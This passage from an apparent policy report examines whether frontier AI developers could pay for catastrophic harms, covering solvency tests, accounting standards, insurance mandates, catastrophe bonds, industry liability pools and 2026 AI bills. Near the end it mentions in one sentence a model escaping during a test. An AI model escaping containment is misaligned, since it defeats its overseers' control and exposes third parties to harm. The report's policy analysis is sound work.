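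OpenAI does not count partners' sales in this way, and the difference helped to cause a $20 billion overestimate of its annualised revenue. In late September 2026 news outlets put the figure at $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, that it was close to $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* attributes the gap to investors who had tried to compare the company directly with Anthropic. BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors had started from an estimate of $40 billion for August and increased it by 70%, the revenue growth that OpenAI had told them about. The result is $68 billion, which is the figure CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny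 of AI valuations* (2026). The two explanations are consistent if the $40 billion already included partners' sales in full.

If a government had set security at 10% of annualised revenue, OpenAI would have owed $7 billion based on the September reports and $5 billion based on the October ones, although nothing about the company had changed.

Valuation is an even worse measure of what a victim could collect. A court can seize what a company owns, but the company's shares belong to its shareholders. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion is based on the offer price for about 5% of its shares. A month earlier New Constructs, a research firm, had estimated that the whole company was worth $150 billion. A developer can raise cash by issuing new shares, and Anthropic has just raised a large sum this way, but investors would probably pay less for new shares after a disaster.

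### The $20 billion test, with 2026 figures

In 2025 Trout asked whether each frontier developer could absorb a liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it was about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not because he expected accidents of that size. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily absorb it, since each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. He defines net assets as assets minus debts but cites pages that list total assets, though correcting this would hardly change the result. He put Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, among the start-ups with mostly intangible assets, alongside Mistral, Cohere and others.

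| Developer | What the public can see | Kind of accounts | Could it pay $20 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | More cash than Anthropic on 30 June 2026 | Alphabet's, US GAAP, audited yearly | Yes |
| Anthropic | $131.7 billion of liquid assets on 30 June, about $105 billion raised since | Prospectus, US GAAP, half-year figures unaudited | Yes |
| OpenAI | Third-quarter revenue and losses, November fundraising | Investor documents, adjusted figures, no public balance sheet | Probably, with investors' help |
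| SpaceX's AI division | Its parent raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 | Parent's, US GAAP | Yes, if the parent must pay |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | Under $1 billion each from listing in January 2026 | Listing documents, IFRS, audited | Very unlikely |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | None published | Unknown |

Anthropic's finances went from doubtful to safe in about eighteen months. A government that had based its rule on the 2025 figures would have badly misjudged the company, and its finances could worsen just as fast. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest of Anthropic's computing deals with stated amounts will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. The cash Anthropic held in June would cover about fifteen months of that.

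OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's report on the same documents, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and an operating loss does not measure cash spent. In November the company raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion, according to *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), from the Russian trade site Sostav. A $20 billion judgment would equal the entire round even at that size. OpenAI could probably still pay, but only if investors agreed to fund a court award instead of new models.

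How much SpaceX's AI division could pay depends on the group's legal structure. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. If the division belongs to the same legal company as the rocket business, all of that company's assets are available to pay victims. If it sits in a subsidiary, victims would ordinarily need a guarantee from the parent to reach the parent's assets. Accounts that split a group into divisions do not settle the question, because they mainly show sales and profits, not which company would owe a judgment.

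Z.ai and MiniMax, a start-up from Shanghai, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A $20 billion judgment would bankrupt either company unless it has since raised many times what it raised in its listing. Of the Chinese developers, only large groups such as Alibaba and Tencent could survive such a judgment, as Google could. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, has no duty to publish its finances, and the success of DeepSeek's models is not evidence of how much money is behind them.

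A $20 billion test is also mild, since that is only a fifth of the damage in the power-grid attack. Anthropic could have paid for all of that damage out of its June cash if its suppliers and customers had stayed.

### Choosing a measure

A regulator that wants proof of ability to pay needs a financial measure that developers cannot easily distort and that is roughly comparable across countries.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
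| --- | --- | --- |
| Net worth | All assets minus all debts | Swings with convertible notes and with how a firm books its spending on models |
| Tangible net worth | The same, without software, patents and other intangibles | Still counts specialised chips at book value |
| Liquid assets | Cash and investments that a firm can sell quickly | A firm can spend them the day after it reports |
| Parent's guarantee | The parent's ability to pay | The parent may fail for the same reason as the subsidiary |

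Net worth is hard to compare between countries, partly because accounting standards treat spending on models differently. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each raise $30 billion and spend $10 billion developing a model. Under US GAAP a firm generally deducts research and development spending at once, with exceptions for some software, so the American developer reports $20 billion of capital. Under IFRS, and similarly under Chinese standards, a firm must record development spending as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to bring in money. If $6 billion of the Chinese developer's spending qualifies, it reports $26 billion of capital. Tangible net worth excludes that asset, so it is $20 billion for both firms.

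It does not remove every difference. Chinese start-ups often sell shares that investors can later require the company to buy back. Under IFRS such shares generally count as debt, while American listed companies usually show them in a separate category between debt and capital. If a developer writes down its chips and their value then recovers, it can reverse the write-down under IFRS, but not under US GAAP (for equipment still in use) or Chinese standards. These differences could run to billions of dollars for a developer that owns its data centres, and a regulator would have to adjust for them or require every developer to report under one standard.

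Credit ratings would avoid some of the accounting, but they measure whether a company will repay its lenders over many years. A victim's main concern is how much money the company would have on the day of the judgment. Anthropic's commitments make its long-term repayment uncertain, and its bonds were rated BB+ in late October, one notch below investment grade, as thezvi notes. It would have failed the version of EPA's financial test that requires an investment-grade rating, even though it held more cash than almost any company in the world.

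Liquid assets come closest to showing what a developer could pay, and the measure hardly varies between accounting standards. But a developer could satisfy a $20 billion rule on 30 June and pay the money to a chip supplier in July. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the developer to stay above the minimum every day, as some bank rules do, or to put the money in a trust. A trust is simpler to check, but it ties up money that the developer would otherwise spend on computing power. That would hurt OpenAI, which has losses of over $10 billion a quarter, far more than Google.

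A parent company's guarantee makes sense for Google and perhaps for SpaceX, because their groups have large businesses outside AI. But these groups are less separate from AI than they look. At the offer price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $149 billion and Amazon's about $159 billion. An accident that ruined confidence in AI would reduce the value of those stakes just when the guarantee was needed.

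Lawmakers can also set thresholds that don't depend on how a firm accounts for its spending. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had over $5 billion of gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. For a "large" developer the figures are $50 million and $1 billion. Development spending covers amounts "paid or incurred" for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the firm deducts them at once or spreads them over years. A developer that spends $10 billion on a model and spreads the cost over five years would report an expense of only $2 billion a year, but the full $10 billion would count towards the threshold.

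The revenue half of the definition is looser because the bill's list of definitions omits gross revenue, so a developer near the threshold might argue about whether its partners' share counts. Few will be near it, since Anthropic alone earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The larger limitation is that both thresholds measure the size of a developer's activities. They could identify which developers must show security, but not whether those developers could pay, since a company can spend $10 billion on development and have nothing left.

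### Who checks the figures

All of these measures depend on an auditor, and the United States and China have fought over access to auditors for more than a decade. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an audit's working papers to check whether the auditor verified the cash. China refused to allow this for firms on its territory, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales.

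Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December of that year. The act requires the SEC to ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position prevents the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress cut the period to two years in 2022. The PCAOB had found in December 2021 that it could not properly inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the SEC began to name the companies at risk, including Alibaba. China signed an agreement on access in August 2022, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding that December. Inspectors then reported serious faults in all four audits they examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm.

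The threat of exclusion evidently worked, since China gave way within two years after refusing for far longer. But it worked on companies that wanted American investors, and the Act does not reach Z.ai or MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong, or DeepSeek, which has not listed anywhere. A financial responsibility requirement could apply the same pressure by threatening access to American customers instead. Officials would accept a developer's accounts only if they could inspect the auditor, and a developer whose government refused inspection would have to post cash or a letter of credit. The rule would not name any country, but whether a Chinese developer could rely on its own balance sheet would depend on Beijing, much as it would under an equivalence determination.

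## Mandatory insurance and catastrophe bonds for frontier AI

A developer whose finances do not satisfy a regulator could try to buy insurance instead, but very little is available. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times. Anyone proposing mandatory insurance therefore has to explain where the money would come from.

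### What insurers sell now

Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. That would cover half a percent of the losses from the power-grid attack. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

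Insurers commit much more to risks they know well. Trout found that airlines and nuclear operators buy single policies worth a few billion dollars, and that some companies hold several. OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of the $20 billion he takes as the upper limit for one company.

Most insured AI risk falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and many are preparing to withdraw it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a general liability policy. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for AI exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of the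 requests. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint.

Insurers have not yet used most of these exclusions. AIG says it has no plans to apply its own, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid those that impose the exclusions. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also increase claims against developers. If a hospital's policy no longer pays for errors by an AI system, injured patients have more reason to sue the company that built it.

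Insurers commonly judge new risks against nine criteria set out by the actuary Baruch Berliner. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI failed three of them and strained five more. One of the criteria it failed concerns the largest possible loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay much more. If every business relies on the same model, and a failure of that model would trigger every claim, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion and has to hold capital against that loss.

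Generative AI also fails the information criterion, because insurers cannot see how a client builds or uses it. CSIS proposes licensing outside organisations to verify AI systems, in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. Some specialist policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain (Bloomberg Law), which would rule out any frontier model.

### A mandate for catastrophes only

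Trout would require a few developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, so he has a commercial interest. But he sees little reason to require the small policies his company sells, and the business would probably go to a different insurer under the mandate he wants.

Trout no longer treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion, so his case for a mandate rests mainly on how competition affects safety. Customers already punish everyday faults, such as invented facts, so a developer that fixes them sells more. Customers are much less likely to reward work on preventing rare disasters, and developers in a race have little reason to spend on it. Competitors can also copy much of the safety research that one developer pays for. After a serious accident, the public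 might turn against careful companies too. An insurer that covered every leading developer would gain from safer practice at all of them, so it would have a reason to fund research and police careless developers.

The way a government writes the mandate makes a large difference to whether this happens.

| Feature | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
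| Harms | A wide range, including small product faults | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a developer's own captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

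Trout thinks the broad mandate would do little. With modest limits spread over many clients, no insurer would find it worthwhile to study any one client closely. Insurers would compete for the new market, collect data on losses and correct their prices later. If the law let them exclude catastrophes, they would. Google and Microsoft would use captive insurers, which have little reason to restrain the companies that own them.

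The problem with the narrow mandate is instead that nobody would sell the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few hundred million dollars of cover might be available at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber policies. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million.

He would therefore let developers form a mutual, as nuclear operators eventually did. A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own and that returns any surplus to them. If developers refused, the government would push insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. The pool would charge more than a mutual, so the threat of it would encourage developers to form the mutual.

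Trout expects a mutual to be the better inspector, because developers could lend it engineers and would vote on its board. But the industry would then own the body that judges whether developers are safe. He also sees a danger in a single insurer under a negligence standard. Courts often measure care by what an industry usually does, so the insurer could hold down claims by keeping the industry's usual level of care low. This is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability.

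A $2 billion policy with a premium of 10% of its limit would cost $200 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September. It would raise the amount victims of the power-grid attack could collect from the hypothetical developer from $10 billion to $12 billion, out of $100 billion. The premium alone would not make that developer buy the $300 million of better security either. Halving the chance of the attack might halve the premium, saving $100 million, and would cut the developer's expected liability by another $50 million. The total saving of $150 million would be half the cost of the security.

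The insurer could make the security a condition of cover, and a developer without cover could not operate. But with $2 billion at risk, a commercial insurer would save only $10 million in expected claims by requiring it. A mutual has a stronger motive, since its members would also suffer from public reaction to a disaster. Trout's proposal therefore depends heavily on the mutual, and on developers agreeing to let competitors judge them.

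Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that anyone could set a sensible premium. Trout calls the challenge undeniable but replies that insurers usually price a danger well once they have recognised it. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims that year. They did badly in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, a risk they had not considered. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable partly because insurers exclude or cap catastrophic losses. His mandate would forbid the most important of those exclusions, so the cyber figures are weak evidence that insurers could price the losses he wants covered.

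The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more hopeful. According to CSIS, they argued in May 2026 that an AI insurance market would develop as the cyber insurance market did. The cyber market took about twenty years to develop.

Compulsory insurance also gives insurers power over who may operate. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from the liability insurance that most large oil ports require, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A mutual owned by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have similar power over DeepSeek. Even if the law required the same $2 billion from everyone, a Chinese developer would be shut out if the mutual rejected it or insisted on inspections that Beijing did not allow. A joint underwriting association with a duty to offer cover would be fairer.

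A Chinese developer might instead offer a policy from a Chinese insurer. The People's Insurance Company of China already sells cover for some infringement claims over AI-generated content, and in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance. American officials would then have to decide whether a policy from a state-controlled company in Beijing meets the requirement.

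### Borrowing from bond investors

Capital markets hold far more money than insurers, and some investors already take on hurricane and earthquake risk through catastrophe bonds, losing some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell these bonds too. Catastrophe bonds are sold to investors rather than posted with a regulator as security, although a regulator could accept them as proof that a developer is able to pay.

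Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for three years. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only for this deal. Investors pay $1 billion into the vehicle, which keeps the money in safe assets such as Treasury bills. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.

To set the coupon, AI Frontiers assumes that disasters would cost investors an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors also want a reward for uncertainty, which in past catastrophe bonds has been roughly two to five times the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes four to six times because the danger from AI is so poorly understood. Adding the expected loss to this reward gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. At 12%, the developer pays $120 million a year for cover against an expected loss of $20 million.

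If no disaster happens, the investors collect $360 million in coupons over three years and get their $1 billion back. If the power-grid attack happens just after the first coupon, the vehicle releases the $1 billion and the investors keep $120 million. (In either case they would normally receive the interest on the Treasury bills as well.)

The coverage does not depend on the solvency of the developer or an insurer, because the money is in the vehicle from the start. But the vehicle should pay victims directly. If it paid the bankrupt developer instead, lenders owed $20 billion would share the money with victims owed $100 billion and take about $167 million of it.

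Full backing also makes the cover expensive. An insurer can support many unrelated policies with the same capital, while the vehicle needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover. At a 12% coupon, covering the whole $100 billion attack would cost $12 billion a year, about a third of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September. AI Frontiers expects a much smaller start. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. It thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would pay for no more than 5% of the attack.

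AI Frontiers also proposes using the coupon to reward safety. Independent assessors would rate each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and a poor rating would add a surcharge. But on $100 million of cover, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year, which would hardly affect a decision about $300 million of security spending. The disclosure might do more good, since a developer would have to publish risk figures and submit to outside audits before investors would buy the bonds.

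Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes seldom move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall sharply just as bondholders lost their principal. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would probably want a higher coupon to pay for this. It argues that if the bonds did not sell at all, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not understand the bonds. If the law required the bonds, the developer would have to stop in either case.

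### Who defines the disaster

A catastrophe bond pays out only when its trigger occurs, and for AI a suitable trigger is hard to define. If the trigger were a court award, investors would pay only if the developer was liable. But victims of a power-grid attack might wait years for a judgment, while the investors' money stayed locked up past the end of a three-year term. A measurable event, such as a blackout of a certain length, would allow much faster payment, but someone would still need to show that an AI model caused the blackout.

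Another option is for the bonds to pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove which model was to blame, but careful developers' bonds would help pay for a careless developer's accident. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

Unclear policy wording can delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware attack. An appeal court ruled in Merck's favour in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the New Jersey Supreme Court heard the case.

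Under a design called AI risk bonds, each developer would define the event that triggers its bond before selling the bond. Proponents argue that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might go wrong, and that an official list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would assess the developer's definition, and investors would demand a higher return if it was too lenient, narrow or vague.

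The proponents' own model undermines their claim about narrow triggers. An investor chooses between a safe asset and the bond. A dollar in the safe asset returns r. A dollar in the bond returns R, or nothing if the trigger occurs, which has probability p. The number a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The two investments are equally attractive when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

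The higher the probability p that the bond triggers, the higher the return R must be for investors. A developer that makes its system safer lowers p and pays investors less, as the proponents intend. But it can also lower p by narrowing the conditions that trigger the bond, even if the system stays just as dangerous.

Suppose the safe asset pays 4% and a is 1. If the trigger has a 2% chance of occurring, investors need a return of 7.8%. If the developer rewrites the trigger so that the chance is 0.1%, investors accept 4.2%. On a $1 billion bond, the lower return saves the developer $36 million a year without any spending on safety.

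A trigger that looks reasonable can be too narrow. A bond that covered only AI systems acting without human instructions, for example, would pay nothing for the power-grid attack, because human attackers used the model. Investors might well penalise a vague trigger, which could cost them their money unexpectedly, but they would have no reason to object to a clear one that is too narrow, since they do best when the bond never pays out.

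The proponents suggest that a neutral body could assign auditors so that developers could not pick lenient ones. Even so, if a bond is to count towards a legal requirement, the regulator should at least set the minimum that every trigger must cover.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman would split what one developer could not pay among the others in proportion to how risky they were. A formula could estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, similarly charges each bank according to its risk.

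Suppose the hypothetical developer has $10 billion of its own, a $2 billion insurance policy and a $1 billion catastrophe bond when it owes $100 billion. The other developers then owe the remaining $87 billion. If there are four, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they owe $34.8 billion, $26.1 billion, $17.4 billion and $8.7 billion. Anthropic could have paid the largest bill from the cash it held in June. OpenAI would probably need its investors' help to pay $17.4 billion, at a time when an AI disaster had made them nervous.

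Friedman's scheme could raise far more than insurance or bonds alone. CSIS describes a more cautious version from July 2026 by 37 authors, including insurance specialists and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay a further amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would act as a backstop. With a $20 billion pool, the government could pay up to $79.5 billion of the cost of the power-grid attack.

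Shared liability could make each developer less careful, because others would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others owe nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous or foreign competitor acquire its staff and technology. The law could instead require the others to contribute once damages exceed a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

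Friedman also thinks some remaining moral hazard could be useful, because the more reckless a developer becomes, the more reason its competitors have to restrain it. Developers might share safety tools, agree on audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He would consider an explicit antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate.

Trout is less sure that having to pay after a disaster would change developers' behaviour before it. He points out that American nuclear operators have had to share each other's excess losses since 1975, but did not police one another effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Those operators at least shared a regulator, while American AI developers have no comparable way to monitor a laboratory in China.

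If DeepSeek's model caused the attack and American courts could not reach its money, the other members of the scheme would owe almost the whole $100 billion. If the law left foreign developers out, victims of a foreign model would have no such fund to compensate them, and foreign developers would avoid a cost that American ones had to pay. A deposit held in the United States would reduce both problems. The law could require the same deposit from every developer, but American companies would have reason to lobby for a larger one from competitors they could not inspect.

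## The frontier AI bills of 2026: who could impose a requirement

Any financial responsibility requirement, including a deposit held in the United States, would need a law to authorize it. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress has several competing proposals. These laws and proposals focus on safety plans, audits and emergency shutdowns. Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July requires a developer to prove that it could pay for harm, and officials would struggle to add that requirement under the powers these two texts give them.

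### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of these duties requires a developer to hold capital or reserves, and the Illinois auditors will check compliance rather than ability to pay.

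New York comes closest to having a suitable regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, puts a new office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Its staff therefore already judge whether firms hold enough money to meet claims. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

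Like a financial responsibility requirement, this rule makes a filing a condition of operating. But the filing covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the payment funds the office, not compensation for victims. A developer with revenue above $500 million that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The office can make rules to implement the act, consider further reporting or publication duties that would help safety and transparency, and require additional information in the disclosure statement. It could therefore plausibly ask developers to list their insurance limits and liquid assets, which would be useful for a company like OpenAI that publishes no balance sheet. It almost certainly could not set a minimum for either unless the legislature added a provision on developers' ability to pay, because the act has none for such a rule to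 implement.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The bill lists topics that frameworks must cover "at a minimum", which leaves some room for additions, but it defines a framework as a set of technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. An insurance policy fits that definition badly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic importance, so an Under Secretary who relied on this wording to require $20 billion in financial security would probably lose in court.

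The Secretary of Commerce would have the stronger power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary could also allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. A bond would make little sense as such a safeguard, because it pays victims after the harm occurs, whereas the Secretary must lift an order once the imminent risk has gone.

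The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency cited that risk to demand financial security before release, the developer could ignore the demand, unless a statute expressly referred to the section. The clause might not apply if the agency cited unpaid compensation instead, but the agency would still need a statute authorizing the demand.

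Large developers would also have to register and name their owners, as in New York. Privately held companies would name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and publicly traded companies only those with 50% or more. A rule that varied by national origin could start from these disclosures, but they show ownership rather than control. The hypothetical developer with American shareholders and Chinese founders would name the American funds, and the founders if their stakes were large enough, but would not have to disclose that the founders held the deciding votes.

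*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without its original Republican co-sponsor, and that there are now two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A licence is the natural place for a financial condition. If Congress made proof of cover a condition of approval, the regulator could refuse a developer that had none.

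The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties. Of the current proposals, this one has the most obvious use for a financial security requirement, because it would create new liabilities to third parties.

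Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a bill. The government could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The duties the law firm lists are testing, safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

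Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The proof would cover developers' conduct rather than their funds, but it could still help with the judgment-proof problem, since a regulator who checks developers' precautions directly depends less on what they stand to lose. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable steps.

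### What the thresholds do

Most of these texts use financial thresholds to decide who must comply, but those thresholds have little to do with a developer's ability to pay. For example, two hypothetical developers might each have trained a model large enough to count and spent $2 billion on development last year. Developer A has $30 billion in the bank but has not sold anything yet. Developer B has earned $600 million from its model but has only $100 million left.

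| Law or bill | Financial threshold | Covers A? | Covers B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act, large developer | Over $500 million of revenue last year | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, large developer | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of development spending in 36 months | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million to train the system, which earned at least $500 million last year | No | Yes |
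| Anthropic's June framework | Over $500 million a year from AI or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Like the New York law and the FRONTIER Act, it would place its heaviest duties on the developer that could pay almost nothing and leave out the one with $30 billion.

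That is defensible for a law about safety reports, which cost little compared with $600 million of revenue, but it would be a poor basis for a financial rule. A's unreleased model could still escape during a test, as OpenAI's did, and its victims could not be sure that the $30 billion would still be there. If a legislature borrowed one of these definitions to decide who must show financial security, it should use training compute or spending and drop the revenue condition. The Under Secretary could not fix this later, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

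The fines would not secure compensation for the victims of the power-grid attack either. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day, but the money would go to the government.

### Liability without money, and money without liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths within a year, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The power-grid attack would qualify, and the victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The hypothetical developer would lose its case much faster, but because the bill requires no insurance, bond or reserve, it would still pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion.

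Two features would increase what victims could collect. The definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over its model development. A rich group that ran its laboratory through a thinly funded subsidiary would therefore owe the damages even if it had not signed a guarantee. Passive investors and lenders would owe nothing. Liability is also joint and several, so a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the developers responsible. If one frontier developer built a model and another extended its abilities, the richer of the two would have to pay whatever the other could not.

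The exemptions weaken this second feature. A company that only hosts, adapts or resells a model has no obligations under the act unless it is a frontier developer in that model's history, though other laws still apply to it. If an American cloud company hosted an open-weight Chinese model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, victims could bring the new claim only against the Chinese developer.

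Open-weight developers would remain liable for foreseeable harm for five years after release, and victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. A developer that released a model in 2027 could therefore be sued in 2038 over an attack in 2032. An "occurrence" insurance policy from 2032 would cover the claim, but a regulator would have to make sure the developer was still buying such a policy five years after release.

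Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would shield a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published its safety reports. A liability insurer pays only what its client owes. If Illinois passed the bill and also required every developer to buy a $2 billion liability policy, the insurer would pay nothing after the power-grid attack unless the victims could prove recklessness. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), weak enforcement or a federal law that overrode state liability rules could undermine compulsory insurance in the same way.

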